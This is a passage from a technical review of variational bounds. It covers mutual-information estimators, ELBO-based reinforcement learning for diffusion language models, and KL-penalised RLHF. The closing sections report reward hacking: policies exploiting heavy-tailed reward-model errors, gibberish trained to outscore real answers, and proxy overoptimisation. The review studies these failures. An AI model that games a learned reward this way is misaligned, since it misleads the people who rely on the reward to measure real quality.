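| SMILE, no clipping | 0.22 | 1.54 | 2.81 | 0.94 |
| SMILE, τ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 2.16 | 0.30 |
| Normalising flows | 0.17 | 0.19 | 3.55 | 1.02 |

The contrastive estimate is at its ceiling of 4.2 nats, with almost no variance. NWJ's variance on the Gaussian data rose from 0.06 at 2 nats to 99 at 10 nats. The mean squared error reported at 10 nats, 28.43, is smaller than the variance, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. SMILE keeps much of its advantage over NWJ without clipping, so part of that advantage comes from how its critic is trained.

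SMILE's clipped objective is no longer a bound on mutual information. If the critic outputs a constant M > τ for every pair, the first term is M and the clipped second term is τ, so the objective is M − τ, which grows without limit as M increases, even with exact expectations. Song and Ermon avoid this by training the critic as a classifier that distinguishes matching pairs from independent ones, and using the clipped formula only to compute the estimate.

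They also tested whether the estimators satisfy basic properties of mutual information. For instance, the estimate for two independent pairs of images should be twice the estimate for one pair. With every critic-based method, this ratio fell towards 1 as they revealed more of each image, as it would if the estimates had hit a ceiling. Estimates from fitted variational autoencoders almost exactly doubled, but they were poor when the mutual information was low.

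### The log N limit

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a better critic or a cleverer bound cannot remove the problem in general. Consider any method that turns N sampled pairs into a number and guarantees, for every possible distribution, that this number is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for N of 50 or more, whatever the distribution, the number is at most

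2 log N + 5

with probability at least 0.96. A million pairs can certify at most about 33 nats, and certifying 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ pairs.

Their proof for KL divergence assumes that we know p exactly but have only N samples from q. It replaces q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The mixture's density is at least p/N everywhere, so the divergence from p to the mixture is at most log N. With probability at least 1/4, N samples from the mixture include none from p, and they are then distributed exactly like samples from q. A method that often reported more than log N on samples from q would therefore be wrong too often on the mixture. For mutual information, the argument instead compares a distribution over very many values with one over roughly N² values, because N samples are rarely enough to tell them apart.

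The theorem contradicts a claim by Belghazi and colleagues in the MINE paper that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially in M for critics with outputs between −M and M. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of a sample average in terms of the range of the quantity being averaged. Here that quantity is exp f, whose range is of order exp M. A critic with outputs between −M and M can give a bound of at most 2M, so a large estimate needs a large M. The paper's separate claim that MINE converges to the right answer with unlimited data still holds.

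*Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) argues that MINE is unlikely to overestimate, because a network can represent only some of the possible functions f. This argument holds in the limit of large samples, but most estimates are too high in the 100-value example with batches of 32. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) gives error bounds for networks and samples of finite size when the distributions meet extra conditions. These bounds are compatible with the theorem, which covers only guarantees that hold for every distribution.

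McAllester and Stratos instead give up the lower bound. Mutual information equals the entropy of x minus its entropy given z, so they fit one model to x alone and another to x given z, and subtract the second model's average loss from the first's. Each loss is an upper bound on an entropy, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. The estimate averages log-probabilities instead of exponentials, so rare events affect it much less. For example, if no loss exceeds 100 nats, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate a given model's average loss to within 1.4 nats with 95% confidence.

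They compared the estimators on 128-dimensional Gaussians, using batches of 128:

| True value | Donsker–Varadhan | MINE | NWJ | Contrastive | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The comparison favours the last column because its models were Gaussian like the data, although logistic models did about as well. McAllester and Stratos tuned every method against the true answer, and warn that the large values for the critic-based methods are unrepresentative because those methods often failed numerically. On real text, the difference of entropies gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure shows that the estimate is not a useful lower or upper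 bound for small values.

### Train-loss hacking

The best critic is log(p/q), so estimating mutual information this way is closely related to estimating the density ratio p/q itself. Engineers use such ratios to detect outliers and to correct for differences between training and test data. Kato and Teshima (2020), in *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation*, describe the same fault there and call it train-loss hacking. One standard method minimises

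½ E_q[r²] − E_p[r]

over functions r. With exact expectations, the minimum is at r = p/q. On finite samples, a network can output B at the samples from p and 0 at those from q, which gives −B. Capping the output doesn't help, because the network then outputs the cap at every sample from p.

Their correction assumes that p/q never exceeds some number R. For a constant C below 1/R, the quantity q − Cp is never negative, so ½ E_q[r²] − (C/2) E_p[r²] cannot be negative either. On finite samples it can be, and Kato and Teshima replace it with zero whenever that happens. The objective becomes

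−E_p[r − (C/2) r²] + max(0, ½ E_q[r²] − (C/2) E_p[r²])

which never falls below −1/(2C). This removes the unlimited reward but not the memorising solution. A network that outputs 1/C at the samples from p and 0 at those from q still reaches the minimum. The course of training therefore matters, and their algorithm can reverse the gradient step when the difference turns negative, though they report similar results without this.

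An outlier test on CIFAR-10 treated one class of photographs as normal and the other nine as outliers. The score is the probability that a random normal image ranks above a random outlier. Over the five classes reported, the correction raised the average score from 0.755 to 0.889 with the same type of network. On MNIST, the uncorrected method already scored at least 0.997.

Their test on synthetic data is less convincing. They estimated the density ratio of two Gaussians whose means differ by 1 in only one dimension, using 1,000 samples from each. In 50 dimensions, the mean squared error was 8.72 for an uncorrected network and 1.61 for the best corrected one. But the true ratio averages 1 and has a variance of e − 1, so an estimator that always returned 1 would have an error of 1.72. The ratio also has no upper limit, which violates the assumption behind the correction.

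### Tighter bounds and worse representations

Many methods train an encoder to maximise an estimate of mutual information, with the aim of learning useful features. The mutual information being estimated then changes during training and may have no maximum, because a continuous code can carry more and more information as its noise shrinks. Belghazi and colleagues clipped the gradients for this reason when they used MINE to make a GAN's images more varied.

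Even an accurate estimate of mutual information would be a poor guide to useful features, because mutual information doesn't change when an invertible function scrambles the code. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) reports that maximising tighter bounds can produce worse representations. It suggests that the methods may succeed because contrastive training resembles metric learning, which places matching items close together and others far apart. Song and Ermon likewise conclude that the success of these objectives may have little to do with mutual information. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) attributes the log N limit to the KL divergence itself. It proposes a measure based on the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so the measure's values aren't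 in nats.

### Recent estimators

Newer estimators mostly gain accuracy by assuming more about the data. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) argues that neural estimates can be reliable if a few underlying variables account for the dependence, the critic's internal dimension matches their number, and there are enough samples to resolve them. Its method stops training early, repeats the estimate on subsets of the data to detect bias, and reports confidence intervals. These checks are not valid for every distribution.

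*Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) handles large populations of neurons by assuming conditional independence, meaning that neurons respond independently once the stimulus is known. The probability of a whole response is then the product of single-neuron probabilities, so there is no need to count the 2¹⁰⁰ possible on–off patterns of 100 neurons. However, any dependence between neurons beyond their shared stimulus would make the estimate wrong.

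The original Donsker–Varadhan bound is also still used. *ML-PWS* (2025) proves that its estimator for experimental time series is a special case of this bound, computed differently from MINE and the contrastive methods. *MINERVA* (2025) selects input features with a critic trained by gradient ascent on MINE's sample objective, which a critic can increase without limit by memorising the samples.

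## Reinforcement learning on diffusion language models with the ELBO in place of the likelihood

The methods above all try to raise a bound, or a number meant to be one. Reinforcement learning also lowers bounds, because it trains the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. In diffusion language models the likelihood is intractable, so the ELBO often replaces it for both kinds of answer. Raising the ELBO of a good answer raises a lower bound on its log-likelihood, but lowering the ELBO of a bad answer may only widen the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, without making the answer less likely, as in the first Gaussian example.

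### Filling in text in any order

Most language models generate text from left to right. The probability of a text is then the product of the probabilities of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and a single pass through the network computes them all. A masked diffusion language model, such as LLaDA or Dream, starts from a row of masks and replaces them with tokens over several steps, in no fixed order. Training masks a random share of the tokens in a real text, and the network learns to predict them from the rest.

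Suppose the model reveals one token at a time in a random order σ. For any one order, the text x has an easily computed probability p(x | σ). The probability of the text itself, π(x), is the average over all orders, and a text of 256 tokens has about 10⁵⁰⁷ of them. The order is therefore a latent variable, and the ELBO moves the logarithm inside the average:

log π(x) = log E_σ[p(x | σ)]

ELBO(x) = E_σ[log p(x | σ)]

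Estimating the ELBO takes little compute. The estimator masks a random number of tokens, adds up their log-probabilities, scales the sum up to the full sequence length and averages over a few draws.

The fixed noising process and the prior both choose every order with equal probability, so the KL term over orders is always zero and has no effect on training. The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood is the KL divergence from the uniform distribution over orders to the true posterior, and it is zero only if the model gives the text the same probability in every order. Pretraining pushes the model towards this, since correct conditional probabilities have the same product in every order.

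### Why bad answers need a likelihood too

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and a program scores them. The advantage A of an answer is its score minus the group average. Training then follows the average of A ∇ log π(x) over the group, where π(x) is the probability the model gives to answer x. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so unless all the scores are equal, some answers have a negative advantage, and training pushes their log-probability down.

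Some methods avoid the ELBO. One, d1, predicts every token from a fully masked answer, which is fast but ignores how the tokens depend on each other. Another treats each denoising step as a separate action with a known probability, which is much slower. Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, timed a version of this second method at 7.5 minutes per update on mathematics problems, against 0.6 minutes for their own method based on bounds.

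With the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood, each answer contributes

A × ELBO = A log π(x) − A × gap

The second term penalises the gap for a good answer but rewards it for a bad one, because A is then negative. In the bad case, the term's gradient is zero when the gap is zero, but once an update opens a gap, training pushes the model to widen it.

### Two tokens

In the smallest example, a model reveals two tokens, each A or B, in a random order. If every prediction gives A and B probability ½ each, both orders give the text AA a probability of ¼, so its log-likelihood and ELBO are both ln ¼ ≈ −1.386.

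Now change only the second step. If the model reveals the left token first and it is A, let the right one be A with probability 1. If it reveals the right token first and it is A, let the left one be A with probability one in a million. The two orders now give AA probabilities of ½ and 0.0000005. Their average is still ¼, so the log-likelihood is still −1.386, but the ELBO is

½(log 0.5 + log 0.0000005) = −7.601

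The gap has grown from zero to 6.215 nats. Each further thousandfold drop in the small probability would lower the ELBO by another 3.45 nats but barely change the log-likelihood.

A model can even do this without changing its output distribution. Suppose it copies the first token when it starts on the left and chooses the opposite token when it starts on the right, making one error in a million in both cases. It still writes AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, but the ELBO of each is −7.6.

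The ELBO also steers training in the wrong direction. Nearly every AA now comes from the left-to-right order, so an exact gradient step against AA would lower the probability of starting with A on the left. The ELBO weights both orders equally, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds is largest for the one-in-a-million probability, twice as large as for the first left-hand A. With exact likelihoods, a penalised answer becomes rare and drops out of later batches. Here AA still makes up a quarter of the samples, so training can keep penalising it and widening the gap.

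The target, expected reward, can't diverge when the rewards are bounded. The ELBO also remains a valid lower bound on the log-likelihood throughout training, so the problem comes entirely from the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood.

### An upper bound for bad answers

Wang and colleagues' method, SPG (sandwiched policy gradient), keeps the ELBO for good answers and uses an evidence upper bound for bad ones. Since the negative advantage reverses the inequality, the combined objective is a lower bound on the one with exact likelihoods. The upper bound comes from Jensen's inequality. For any power β of at least 1,

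log π(x) ≤ (1/β) log E_σ[p(x | σ)^β]

At β = 1 the two sides are equal, and larger powers give more weight to the orders in which the text is most probable. With two orders, the right side can exceed the log-likelihood by at most log 2, however improbable the text becomes in one of them. Making the text even less probable in an order where it is already improbable hardly lowers this bound, so training gains little from it.

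For a long text, this bound is as intractable as the likelihood, because it too takes the logarithm of an average over whole orders. Wang and colleagues derive a computable version in three steps:

1. For a single token, only one step of the noising process matters, the one at which the token becomes a mask. The average then contains only the network's prediction for that token, raised to the power β.
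2. For a whole text, they bound the average of a product by a product of averages, one for each token, times a constant.
3. They drop the constant, since it doesn't depend on the network and has no effect on the gradient.

This leaves a sum over tokens of (1/β) log E[p(token | partly masked text)^β], where E is a weighted average over states in which that token is masked.

The constant matters for whether the result is a bound. It vanishes only if β is at least the number of tokens, and Wang and colleagues used values between 1 and 2 for texts of hundreds of tokens. For n tokens and m equally likely masking times, the formula for the constant gives (n²/β) log m. That is 18.4 nats for two tokens, a thousand masking times and β = 1.5, and it goes to infinity as the steps become finer. The gradient is that of a true upper bound, but one so loose that lowering it guarantees little about the likelihood.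 Without the constant, the number can fall below the log-likelihood, as it does in the altered two-token model, whose log-likelihood is −1.386:

| Power β | True upper bound | Computed version, without the constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.386 | −1.674 |
| 1.5 | −1.155 | −1.416 |
| 2 | −1.040 | −1.275 |

Sampling adds a further error. This version takes the logarithm of a sample average, as MINE does, so estimates of the upper bound from a few masked copies tend to be too low. In the two-token case, estimates from a single copy would average to the ELBO itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and also tried a looser bound that can be estimated without it, using log u ≤ u − 1, but it performed worse. Their preferred version averages the upper-bound estimate and the ELBO with equal weight, which makes the gradients less noisy but restores half of the reward for widening the gap.

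They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, on four tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH500), Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and Sudoku. With answers of 256 tokens, the mixed version scored 86.1% on GSM8K, 40.0% on MATH500, 70.7% on Countdown and 94.0% on Sudoku, compared with 82.5%, 37.4%, 52.3% and 67.0% for the best earlier methods in their comparison. The Sudoku prompts included three worked examples.

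A further comparison changed only the treatment of bad answers. The scores are averages over answer lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens.

| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower the ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Lower the upper-bound estimate | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Lower the mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

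Lowering the ELBO of bad answers worked far better than ignoring them, even though lowering a lower bound doesn't guarantee a lower likelihood. Switching to the upper bound added little except on Sudoku. On Countdown, the masking method mattered more. LLaDA writes in blocks from left to right and can unmask tokens in any order only within a block. When Wang and colleagues masked the training texts in the same way, the upper-bound version's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 69.3%. They reported the checkpoint with the best test accuracy in each run, so a run that deteriorated later could still score well.

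### Keeping the bound tight

Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe the failure in *DiPOD* as two linked drifts. The ELBO first moves away from the log-likelihood, and then its gradient moves away from the true policy gradient. They argue that SPG is also susceptible to the second drift, because a valid bound can still have the wrong gradient wherever it isn't tight.

They measured the first drift in the two-token model, where every quantity has an exact formula. The rewards were 0.8 for AA, 0.7 for BA and 1 for the other two texts, and the gap started at zero. Over 1,500 steps, the gap grew substantially under plain ELBO gradients. It grew less under SPG but was still considerable. The gradients were exact, so sampling noise can't explain the growth.

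The remedy alternates between self-distillation and a few policy updates. In self-distillation, the model generates answers and trains on them to raise their ELBO, whatever their scores. Ideally, this closes the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood without changing what the model writes. The accompanying theorem relies on the fact that a smooth, non-negative function must be nearly flat where it is close to zero. If the average gap is ε, the error in the gradient is at most proportional to √ε, so a small enough step improves the expected reward unless the true gradient is already that small. The theorem assumes that the network can represent, with no gap, each policy it reaches.

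Running self-distillation to convergence before each update would be slow, so the practical version adds λ ∇ELBO to the update for every answer, good or bad. On average, this term shrinks the gap between the ELBO and log π without pushing the model to repeat what it has just written. The ELBO's gradient is ∇ log π minus the gradient of the gap, and ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own answers because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1.

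The table gives Jiang and colleagues' results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct with 256-token answers and λ = 0.05. None of the prompts included worked examples.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| Plain ELBO | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| Plain ELBO, with added term | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
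| SPG, with added term | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

Training on the plain ELBO made the model worse at Countdown, while training with the added term brought its score to 75.4%. The gains on GSM8K are below two points. Jiang and colleagues suspect that harder mathematics needs longer chains of reasoning than the fixed answer length allows.

The largest gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Jiang and colleagues warn that results can differ substantially between random seeds, and they used the seed from the SPG code throughout. Sudoku runs tended to end near 25%, 40% or 100%, so a single run near 100% is weak evidence about the average. At 128 and 512 tokens, plain SPG did better than the version with the added term on both Countdown and Sudoku. On Countdown at 128 tokens, for instance, it scored 68.8% against 44.5%. The results are also sensitive to the term's weight, λ. On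 Countdown at 256 tokens, the score was 55.5% with λ = 0.03, 80.1% with 0.05 and 52.7% with 0.07.

The baselines also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues reported 70.7% for SPG on Countdown at 256 tokens. Measured against that baseline, the gain would be about 9 points instead of 28. Nobody can compute the exact likelihood of a long text under LLaDA, so there is only indirect evidence that the added term works there by closing the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood.

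Jiang and colleagues also tried the idea on a simulated humanoid robot that learns to imitate recorded movements. One round of self-distillation before training sped up learning on all six movements and added about a minute and a half to a run of roughly four hours.

### The decoder as a second source of error

*GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes instability and collapse to two mismatches. The first is the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood, and the second is between the random orders the ELBO assumes and the way these models actually generate text. Decoders usually work block by block and unmask the tokens with the most confident predictions first, often two or more at once. The text then comes from a distribution that differs from π, so even a tight ELBO would describe the wrong distribution. The large effect of block-wise masking in Wang and colleagues' experiments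 fits this account. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that these errors can cause outright collapse, and do not test it themselves.

Their method does without a likelihood. It starts from the objective of maximising reward under KL penalties that keep the model near its previous and original versions. As in the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the best policy multiplies a baseline distribution by the exponential of the reward, here written ψA. They apply the same rule to predictions from a partly masked text x_t, and minimise

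(log p_new(x | x_t) − log p_old(x | x_t) − ψA)²

plus a similar term for the original model. The full target includes a normalising constant, which they either ignore or remove by centring the log-probabilities over the vocabulary.

The squared error sets a finite target for bad answers. If ψA is −2, the log-probability should fall by 2 nats, and a fall of 10 would give a squared error of 64. In the two-token model with all probabilities at one half, a penalty on AA alone would require the same fall from both half-finished texts, which keeps the two orders equally probable and the gap at zero. In general the match can't be exact, because the network predicts the hidden tokens independently of each other, whereas the reward depends on the whole answer.

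### Methods that train stably on the ELBO

Other researchers use the ELBO for good and bad answers alike and report no collapse. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, treat the whole answer as a single action. Their method, ESPO, weights each answer by an estimate of how much its probability has changed since the model generated it:

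exp[(ELBO_new − ELBO_old) / L]

Without the division by L, the number of tokens, a change of 0.05 nats per token in a 256-token answer would give a ratio of about 360,000 instead of 1.05, and they found that version unusable. Once the ratio for a bad answer falls below a set limit, the answer stops contributing to the update.

The table shows averages over three answer lengths for LLaDA-8B. Tang and colleagues compiled them from earlier papers and their own runs. GDSD is their method without centring.

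| Method | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 22.2 | 33.9 | 78.0 |
| SPG | 82.4 | 69.9 | 84.2 |
| ESPO | 86.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
| GDSD | 89.4 | 83.1 | 85.4 |

On this model, ESPO comes within about three points of the likelihood-free method. The gap is much larger on Dream-7B, where ESPO scores 71.8% on Sudoku and GDSD with centring scores 91.4%. When Tang and colleagues ran SPG themselves, it scored 88.2% on Sudoku at 256 tokens, whereas Jiang and colleagues had found 25.1%. Differences in rewards, training settings or the random seed can evidently matter as much as the choice of bound. Tang and colleagues also list LLaDA2.1, a later LLaDA model, among the systems that use the ELBO as a surrogate.

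The ELBO may work in some experiments and fail in others partly because of how the algorithm divides it up. The ELBO is a sum over tokens, but only the total is a bound, and one token's share isn't the log of any conditional probability. When Ou and colleagues gave each token its own ratio based on its share, training on Sudoku improved at first and then collapsed, while the version with one ratio per answer remained stable. Jiang and colleagues built their plain ELBO baseline by substituting ELBOs into d1, which works token by token, and this may explain some of the baseline's poor performance.

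Cancellation may also help, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood changes equally for good and bad answers, the change has no net effect on the objective. Using the ELBO then misdirects training only when the gap can widen for bad answers in particular. But cancellation can't be relied on, because the gap still grew in the experiment with two-token texts, where texts with opposite rewards share most of their predictions.

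The limit on the ratio slows the drift but doesn't stop it. If the limit is 0.8, the ELBO of a 256-token answer can fall by 57 nats before the answer stops contributing. In the next batch, the ratio is measured against the updated model, so the ELBO can fall further. FPO++, a related method for robot control, instead gives bad samples a quadratic penalty, which pulls their ratio back towards 1. Jiang and colleagues point out that this penalty acts much like their own added term.

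### KL penalties computed from ELBOs

Many reinforcement learning methods also subtract a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference, usually the model before training. With ELBOs in place of log π_new and log π_ref, the estimated divergence becomes

KL − (average gap of the new model − average gap of the reference)

If the new model's gap widens, the estimate falls and can become negative. A model could move far from the reference and still appear close to it.

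The two-token model shows the size of the error. Let the reference give every prediction probability one half, and let the new model be the one that copies from the left and chooses the opposite from the right. Both write the same four texts equally often, so the true KL divergence is zero. The ELBO of every text has changed by u = −6.2. Ou and colleagues compared three standard ways of turning such differences into a penalty:

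| Penalty | Formula | Value in the example | Training on Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | u | −6.2 | Fluctuated, then collapsed |
| k2 | u²/2 | 19.3 | Stable, with the highest reward |
| k3 | exp(−u) − 1 + u | 492.8 | Stayed at a low reward |

They attribute the failure of k3 to its exponential. The identity behind Jiang and colleagues' added term may explain the failure of k1. If training differentiates the penalty answer by answer, subtracting k1 pushes down the ELBO of everything the model writes. This push would average to zero with exact likelihoods, but with ELBOs it tends to widen the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, which is the reverse of what the added term in DiPOD does.

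The k2 penalty grows with the square of any change in the ELBO, so it discourages a widening gap and may help keep ESPO stable. It is no more accurate as a measure of KL divergence, since it gives 19.3 nats for two models with identical output. The penalty would be just as large for the opposite change, in which a model tightens a loose bound without changing the texts it writes.

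## Maximising a learned reward under a KL penalty

Language models that generate text from left to right have exact likelihoods, unlike diffusion language models, but the usual objective for tuning them is an ELBO, up to a constant factor.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. It gives each output x a score r(x). Training then adjusts the language model π to maximise

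J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of divergence from it.

### The tuning objective as an ELBO

Dividing J by β gives the bracket of the Donsker–Varadhan formula with f = r/β. The objective can therefore be rewritten as

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

with Z = E_π₀[exp(r/β)] and π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret J/β as an ELBO. The output is the latent variable, the starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood and the tuned model approximates the posterior π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the derivation and notes that it is mathematically the same as the basic proof behind variational inference.

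Training changes π but not Z, so any rise in J comes from a smaller KL divergence between π and π*. In a variational autoencoder, the ELBO can rise while the likelihood falls, but here the quantity that J bounds is constant.

Suppose a model has three possible outputs. A has probability 0.70 and reward 0, B has probability 0.29 and reward 1, and C has probability 0.01 and reward 2.

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average reward | KL from start |
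|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.342 | 0.643 | 1.63 | 2.68 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.61 |

Without the penalty, the optimal model writes C every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which reward maximisation made text less fluent and less varied. With the penalty, the optimal model keeps some probability on every output the starting model could produce, which preserves much of the starting model's fluency and diversity.

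The computed objective can still differ from J. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) cites an analysis showing that some common ways of calculating the KL penalty are biased, for instance when the samples come from an older version of the model and aren't reweighted.

### How the reward's tail limits the penalty

As with any Donsker–Varadhan objective, the penalty keeps J finite only if Z is finite. A bounded reward guarantees this, but if the reward is unbounded, whether Z is finite depends on β and on how quickly high scores become rare under the starting model.

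Suppose the reward has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Then Z = β/(β − 1) for β > 1 and is infinite for β ≤ 1. If tuning stretches the distribution to an exponential with mean m, the KL divergence is m − 1 − log m. The table shows the resulting values of J.

| β | m = 2 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | −3.39 | −88.8 |
| 1 | 1.69 | 3.30 | 5.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 6.65 | 52.8 |

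At β = 2, the objective has a maximum of 1.39 at m = 2. At β = 1, it grows without limit, but only logarithmically, and at β = 0.5 it grows in proportion to m.

A cap on the KL divergence would work here even though a small penalty doesn't. Capping the divergence at 1 nat would keep the average reward at or below 3.15. Some implementations approximate a cap by adjusting β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value.

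For a Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, Z is finite for every positive β. The optimum raises the average reward by σ²/β at a cost of σ²/(2β²) nats, so a divergence of K nats buys a gain of

σ √(2K)

This may explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, which Korbak and colleagues left unexplained.

### A reward with a heavy tail

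The tail of a heavy-tailed reward distribution falls more slowly than any exponential, so the normalising constant Z is infinite for every penalty weight β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that capping the KL divergence fails too, because for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, there are policies that combine an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

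Suppose the probability that r exceeds t is 1/t² for t of at least 1, so the average reward is 2. Rewards above one million then have a probability of 10⁻¹². Now increase their share to 0.1%, keeping the relative probabilities within each group of outputs the same. The average reward above one million is two million, so the overall average rises by about 2,000. The KL divergence is

0.001 log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 log 0.999 ≈ 0.020

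The simpler upper limit in the proof by Kwa and colleagues puts the divergence at 0.028 nats at most. β would have to be about 100,000 for the penalty to outweigh the gain. Even that β would not be enough if the model instead moved one output in a million to rewards above one billion, because the gain would again be about 2,000 but the divergence would be only 0.000027 nats.

A language model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are bounded and J can't be infinite. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well.

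### What happens to true utility

Kwa and colleagues write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. They prove that if V is light-tailed and the errors make U heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some sequence of policies sends the average of U to infinity while the KL divergence from the starting model goes to zero. Along this sequence, the average of V approaches a value no higher than the starting model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

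The proof doesn't require V and X to be independent. It works because a small KL divergence can't change the average of a light-tailed quantity by much. If V is Gaussian under the starting model, for example, the 0.020 nats above can raise its average by at most 0.2 standard deviations, while the learned reward rises by 2,000.

The result shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would grow under an ordinary penalty, which might allow V to grow as well. They are more pessimistic about a capped divergence, because once the reward is large, making the exploit more extreme raises it more than keeping answers good does. They also consider selecting outputs whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold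 brings the average utility of the selected outputs back to that of the starting model.

The KL penalty works well when the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. The weight exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so independence means the optimum reweights V exactly as it would without error. If V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero. The error tails must be lighter than any exponential, because otherwise no optimum exists for small β. The errors inflate the reported reward and use up some of the KL divergence, but they don't reduce the true gain.

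Dependence between V and X can undo this even when both are light-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is a standard Gaussian, and X is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The highest learned rewards then come mostly from mediocre outputs with large errors. As β approaches zero, the average utility approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

### Testing the tails of real reward models

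Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked approximately Gaussian, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic starting model, Starling's scores also looked approximately Gaussian.

Random samples give little information about extremely rare outputs, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.019 (they report 0.026, which doesn't match their own figures). With a heavy-tailed reward, the same divergence could raise the average reward by far more.

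A stronger search can find much higher scores. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write gibberish that scores highly under Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model then ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. In one version of the attack, all 800 evaluated responses scored above GPT-5's corresponding answers. Random token sequences scored low, so sampling can miss serious errors entirely. Whether a KL penalty would prevent this kind of exploit depends on both the gibberish's score and how improbable it is under the starting model.

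### Measured over-optimisation

Learned rewards can mislead training even without a heavy tail. To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check proxy models of three million to three billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

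They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

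reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. According to these formulas, the gain in gold score from best-of-n falls back to zero at 4 times the KL divergence where it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

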